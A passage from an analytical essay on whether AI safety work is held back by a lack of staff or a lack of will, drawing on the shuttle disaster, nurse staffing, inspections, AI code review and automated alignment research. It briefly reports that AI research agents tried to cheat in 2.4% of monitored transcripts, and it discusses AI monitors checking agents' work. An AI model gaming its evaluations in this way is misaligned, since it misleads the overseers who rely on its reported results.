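The Board also compared NASA with organisations that let independent engineers decide whether a system was safe. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, has no schedule or cost pressure of its own. Expendable rockets launched under its checks failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the checks probably don't explain the whole gap.

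### What each study changed

| Source | What changed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Batson | How late students thought they were | 63% helped with time to spare, 10% when late | Only 40 students |
| Webb and Sheeran | Strength of people's intentions | Intentions rose by 0.66, behaviour by 0.36 | Treatments may have worked in other ways |
| McHugh and colleagues | Nurses per patient, by law | Fewer deaths in hospitals under the rule | No lottery between hospitals |
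| Levine and colleagues | Whether an inspector came | 9% fewer injuries | Advice mixed with fear of fines |
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board | Staff, budget and schedule together | Loss of the shuttle and its crew | One case with no comparison |

More nurses improved results in hospitals and more enforcement improved them in workplaces, so evidence that one barrier matters does not rule out the other. Suppose 100 companies each complete four AI reviews a year, and 50 lack staff while the other 50 lack willingness. An extra employee adds two reviews a year at each company that lacks staff and none elsewhere, an average gain of one. An inspection adds two at each company that lacks willingness and none elsewhere, also an average gain of one. Separate experiments on hiring and inspections would find the same average gain, and neither would show which barrier was holding back a particular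 company.

A better experiment would randomly assign companies to get an extra tester, an inspection, both or neither. If getting both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, many companies probably face a second limit once the first is removed, as the fictional lender does.

### What transfers poorly to AI

The Queensland study could concentrate on staff numbers because nursing methods are well established, whereas an extra AI tester may not know how to make a model safer. The benefit of added staff is roughly the number of additional checks multiplied by the harm that each check prevents. That harm may be reasonably predictable for a lender's fairness test, but nobody has a good estimate for a frontier model with unfamiliar abilities, and some tests could prevent almost none. More staff could then complete many more reviews but improve safety very little.

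Inspections have a similar limit. A factory inspector can compare a machine with a written rule, but experts still disagree about how to show that an advanced model will behave well outside its tests. The California result probably transfers best to things an inspector can see, such as access controls, usage logs and whether a required fairness test took place. In other areas, companies may learn to satisfy the inspector without making their systems safer, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

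AI researchers also have fewer outcomes to count. Hospital deaths are common enough for a study of nearly half a million patients to detect a change. Catastrophes caused by AI would be too rare for that, so an experiment on frontier safety would have to count something else, such as serious flaws that testers find before a launch. However, finding more flaws could mean either better testing or a worse model.

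Then there is the number of organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment needs about

n = 15.7/d²

participants in each group. For an effect as large as the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran found for behaviour, that is about 121 companies per group, or 242 in all. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Researchers could instead assign projects at random within one company, but even the lender's sixty systems, split into two groups of thirty, would reliably reveal only an effect of about 0.72 or more.

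The evidence on hurry should transfer better, because engineers at an AI company, like the seminary students, have deadlines and people waiting for them. NASA's experience may be the closest match. The agency reduced its oversight of the shuttle in response to a 1995 review that called it "mature and reliable", but the Board considered it still a developmental vehicle whose unexpected behaviour needed constant study. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position whenever it relies on tests from an older model to judge a new one.

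NASA's engineers did something comparable when they estimated the damage to Columbia's wing with a formula that earlier tests had checked only against small pieces of debris. The Board's best estimate was that the foam had about 400 times the volume of those pieces. Assigning more engineers would not have made the formula valid for a piece that size. New impact tests with large pieces of foam could have shown the danger, but NASA would have had to run them before the launch.

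## What happened when organisations added staff, tools or legal duties

Experiments like those on nurses and inspections are rare in AI, but organisations have been adding staff, tools and legal duties, and each addition is a rough test of what was holding safety work back. More staff or better tools should help if the obstacle was a shortage of them. If the obstacle was leaders' priorities, safety work should improve only when something changes what leaders stand to gain or lose, such as a law or a customer's demand. Companies seldom change one thing at a time, so most results are hard to attribute to a single change.

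### New responsible AI roles

The longest before-and-after record comes from interviews with practitioners. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many said they had never tested a model for fairness. Deng and colleagues describe developers who found biases by chance, and employers who told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated posts for responsible AI engineers, user researchers and policy analysts. Several companies now have their own procedures for fairness testing, and some teams consider bias while they are still deciding what the model should do.

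The resource explanation predicts this pattern, but other things changed in the same years. Free fairness toolkits spread, the European Union wrote its AI Act, and practitioners became more aware of the issues. Researchers also interviewed mostly different people each time, and for some later studies they recruited fairness specialists, who would probably have described more testing in any year.

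Some employers made good documentation part of their staff's performance targets, and those staff kept up the work although it was laborious. This change looks more like an incentive than a resource. A few companies have set up review boards for algorithms, but these have done less, and they often lack authority, funding or a place in the development process.

New staff take time to become useful. Many of the reviewed studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI lacked the training for it. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, which does little when other data, such as job titles, also reveal sex. Experienced people are also scarce. The 28 "experienced" researchers Anthropic recruited for an experiment on AI safety research had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average.

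Suppose the fictional lender decides in January to hire a second data scientist. Advertising the post and waiting out a notice period takes five months. The new hire then spends three months learning the job, which takes up half of the first data scientist's review time. After that, output rises from one review a month to two. The lender finishes 5 reviews by the end of May, 1.5 from June to August and 8 in the last four months, for a total of 14.5, against 12 without the hire. In the second year it finishes 24. A director who checked progress at the end of August would count 6.5 reviews, compared with 8 without the hire, and might conclude that a lack of staff had never been the problem.

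### When AI does the writing

Software can do some of the work without waiting for recruits, and the best evidence of its effects comes from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits.

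Output per developer reached the target in the tenth month. The stricter estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and removes company-wide trends, is a rise of about 1.5 times. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and most of the remaining gain came with months of practice. The announcement itself had little effect, but the target prompted most of the developers to start using one of the two tools, so the incentive seems to have worked by getting people to use them.

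Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold, more than their share of the total did. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. AI seems to have sped up other parts of the job but not careful reading.

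The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The shortage of reviewers was also partly the company's choice, because it set a target for writing code and none for reviewing it. It could have asked developers to spend some of the time they saved reviewing each other's code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code humans review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

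AI developers' own open-source code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that AI had helped to write, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other developers.

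Safety reviews would probably hit the same limit. If an AI tool drafted the lender's fairness tests and the data scientist spent four hours checking each one instead of ten writing it, the ten hours available each month would cover 2.5 reviews. But the product managers allow systems to be frozen for only two weeks a month, so the lender could complete only two.

### AI that does safety research

Frontier developers have started to use AI for safety research itself. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that progress on alignment was "bottlenecked by human researchers", because there were far more promising directions than people to pursue them. To ease this, they gave AI agents a research problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

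share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

Two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic reports that its Claude agents scored 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the results disappeared in production, so the score overstated what the company had gained.

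A second experiment, from August 2026, went further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents work on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, try it on a small model for half an hour, read the score and try again. For each benchmark b, the score was

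closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. That average is zero if any one of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

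In a test closer to real work, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 released after full training. But some of the most important failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements survive further training, and a monitor found that agents had tried to cheat in 2.4% of the transcripts.

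These results are fairly good evidence that researchers' hours limited this kind of work. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and the cheaper hours made it possible to try many more ideas. The limit then becomes the people who build the benchmarks and judge the methods. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees. If a researcher spent half an hour reading about each of the 150 methods they produced, that would cost $11,250, nearly twelve times as much as the search. Anthropic used AI monitors to read the code, which saves that money, but people still have to decide how far to trust the monitors.

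OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power may matter more as the other limits ease.

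Computing power is therefore becoming part of the cost of employing a researcher. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. At that rate, a safety team of 25 working 250 days would use about $3.8 million worth a year. That is a tiny sum for a company with about $40 billion in revenue, but a safety team that had to request it every quarter could fall behind product teams of the same size.

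### A third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that large technology companies and public funders set aside at least a third of their AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use.

No frontier developer is known to have adopted this share. The closest was OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which Fortune's sources said it never kept. In an August 2026 interview quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he did not give a share. Anthropic's 6% of research compute would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third, though compute is only part of a research budget.

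A share of the current budget has an advantage over a fixed amount because it grows with the company. Safety teams also don't have to argue for their funding every quarter. The main difficulty is again deciding what counts as safety work, since a developer could get much of the way to a third by relabelling commercial work. If funding rose suddenly, there might also be too few qualified people to hire, so much of the money might go on higher salaries. Developers could probably spend it faster on computing power, especially if agents do more of the research.

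Events at OpenAI in August show why someone might still want to reserve a share of computing power for safety work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used by the most advanced models in its reinforcement learning research fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models rose by 17%, absorbing about 85% of the freed computing power. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally move to other research. Restricting a risky activity therefore does not shift computing power to safety work unless another rule allocates it there.

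Organisations don't need to agree on a share of resources for monitoring costs, such as OpenAI's overhead of about 20%, because these costs rise automatically with the risky activity. But spending on monitoring doesn't fund research into safer models.

### What the rules say about resources

Governments have mostly asked organisations to devote enough resources to safety without specifying an amount. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. They promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to meeting their other commitments, which include publishing a safety framework. The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides what is sufficient.

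Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. The chapter also gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most model evaluations, much longer than the few days that some outside testers described in July 2026.

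The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that covers resources. Companies that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A lender that scores European loan applicants would have to meet this second duty, and its half-time manager might not qualify for the oversight role.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, so they are not yet in force. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the general application date of 2 August 2026 or, according to ComplexDiscovery, the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

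| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Sufficient resources" for safety promises | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Staff, money, information and computing power suited to the risk | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Office can enforce the law behind it |
| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Measures to support it | In force, weakened in July 2026 |
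| AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit scoring | Competent and trained overseers, management of resources | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. They also accepted companies' complaints about the burden. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now requires only measures to support that knowledge. The European Union based this change on consultations and on data about smaller firms. The burden on small firms may well be real, but the firms consulted had a reason to emphasise it.

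The amendment may also give companies a reason to launch early, whether they are short of reviewers or unwilling to hire any. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities use them. If the lender starts using its loan model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to meet the duties.

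Enforcing the EU AI Act also takes staff. Lawmakers wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office "adequate human, financial and technical resources", but they put this in the introductory part of the law, which doesn't create duties, and made it subject to the EU's budget process. California's random inspections reduced injuries because inspectors visited workplaces. Without enough inspectors, the Act's duties on resources would be closer to the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul.

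### Four arguments for more resources

In the meantime, practitioners have had to argue for the work themselves. Deng and colleagues found four arguments that they use with teams and leaders. The first is that the work can take less effort, for instance with tools that fit into existing routines and explain which test to use. The others are that it protects long-term profit and reputation, that customers want it, and that current or future laws require it. These last three appeal to leaders' interests rather than addressing resources, which suggests that many practitioners see priorities as a large part of the problem.

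Making the work easier helps only people who already intend to do it. In the field study, data scientists had ready-made templates and the task was fairly easy, but they ignored the templates and did not do the work.

The profit argument depends on who would pay for the harm. Suppose a review of the lender's loan model costs $4,000 in staff time and $20,000 in delay, and halves a 4% chance of a $2 million settlement. It avoids $40,000 in settlement costs on average, so even a director who cares only about money should approve it. But if rejected applicants rarely learn why, and a settlement would be only $200,000, the same review avoids $4,000 and the argument fails, although the applicants are harmed just as much. Several of the reviewed studies warn that companies persuaded this way tend to do the ethical work that suits their business, or treat it as public relations.

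Customer demand is more immediate. In two recent studies, work on explaining models gained support once buyers visibly asked for it. This is some of the better evidence that incentives matter, since customers made the work more valuable without supplying any staff. Customer demand works best for things buyers notice. A bank's business customers, for example, are more likely to ask for explanations than for tests of rare failures.

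Regulation gives practitioners a reason for safety work that the whole company recognises, especially where a legal department already has influence. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write policies, create roles and set aside money while a law is still pending. If so, the Act had some of its effect before its duties applied, and postponing them may have weakened an argument that was already persuading companies. No study has yet compared companies' spending before and after the delay.

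The objection to relying on regulation is that legal duties produce paperwork when organisations lack the capacity to carry them out. Lauren Edelman, a legal scholar, studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Because the laws were vague, firms set up personnel offices and formal procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith even where little had changed at work. Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues think it may already be happening in responsible AI, and recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. They also want rules to encourage dedicated roles and training, so that companies have people able to do the work.

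If a new law gave the lender three months to file an assessment of each of its forty unreviewed systems, it could review only three properly at its current pace. The half-time manager would fill in the other thirty-seven forms without testing the systems. A rule that a qualified person must run each test, with the results open to inspection, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, much as Queensland's hospitals had to put nurses on the wards to meet their staffing rule. The lender would then have to hire testers, borrow some from its product teams or switch off some of the systems.
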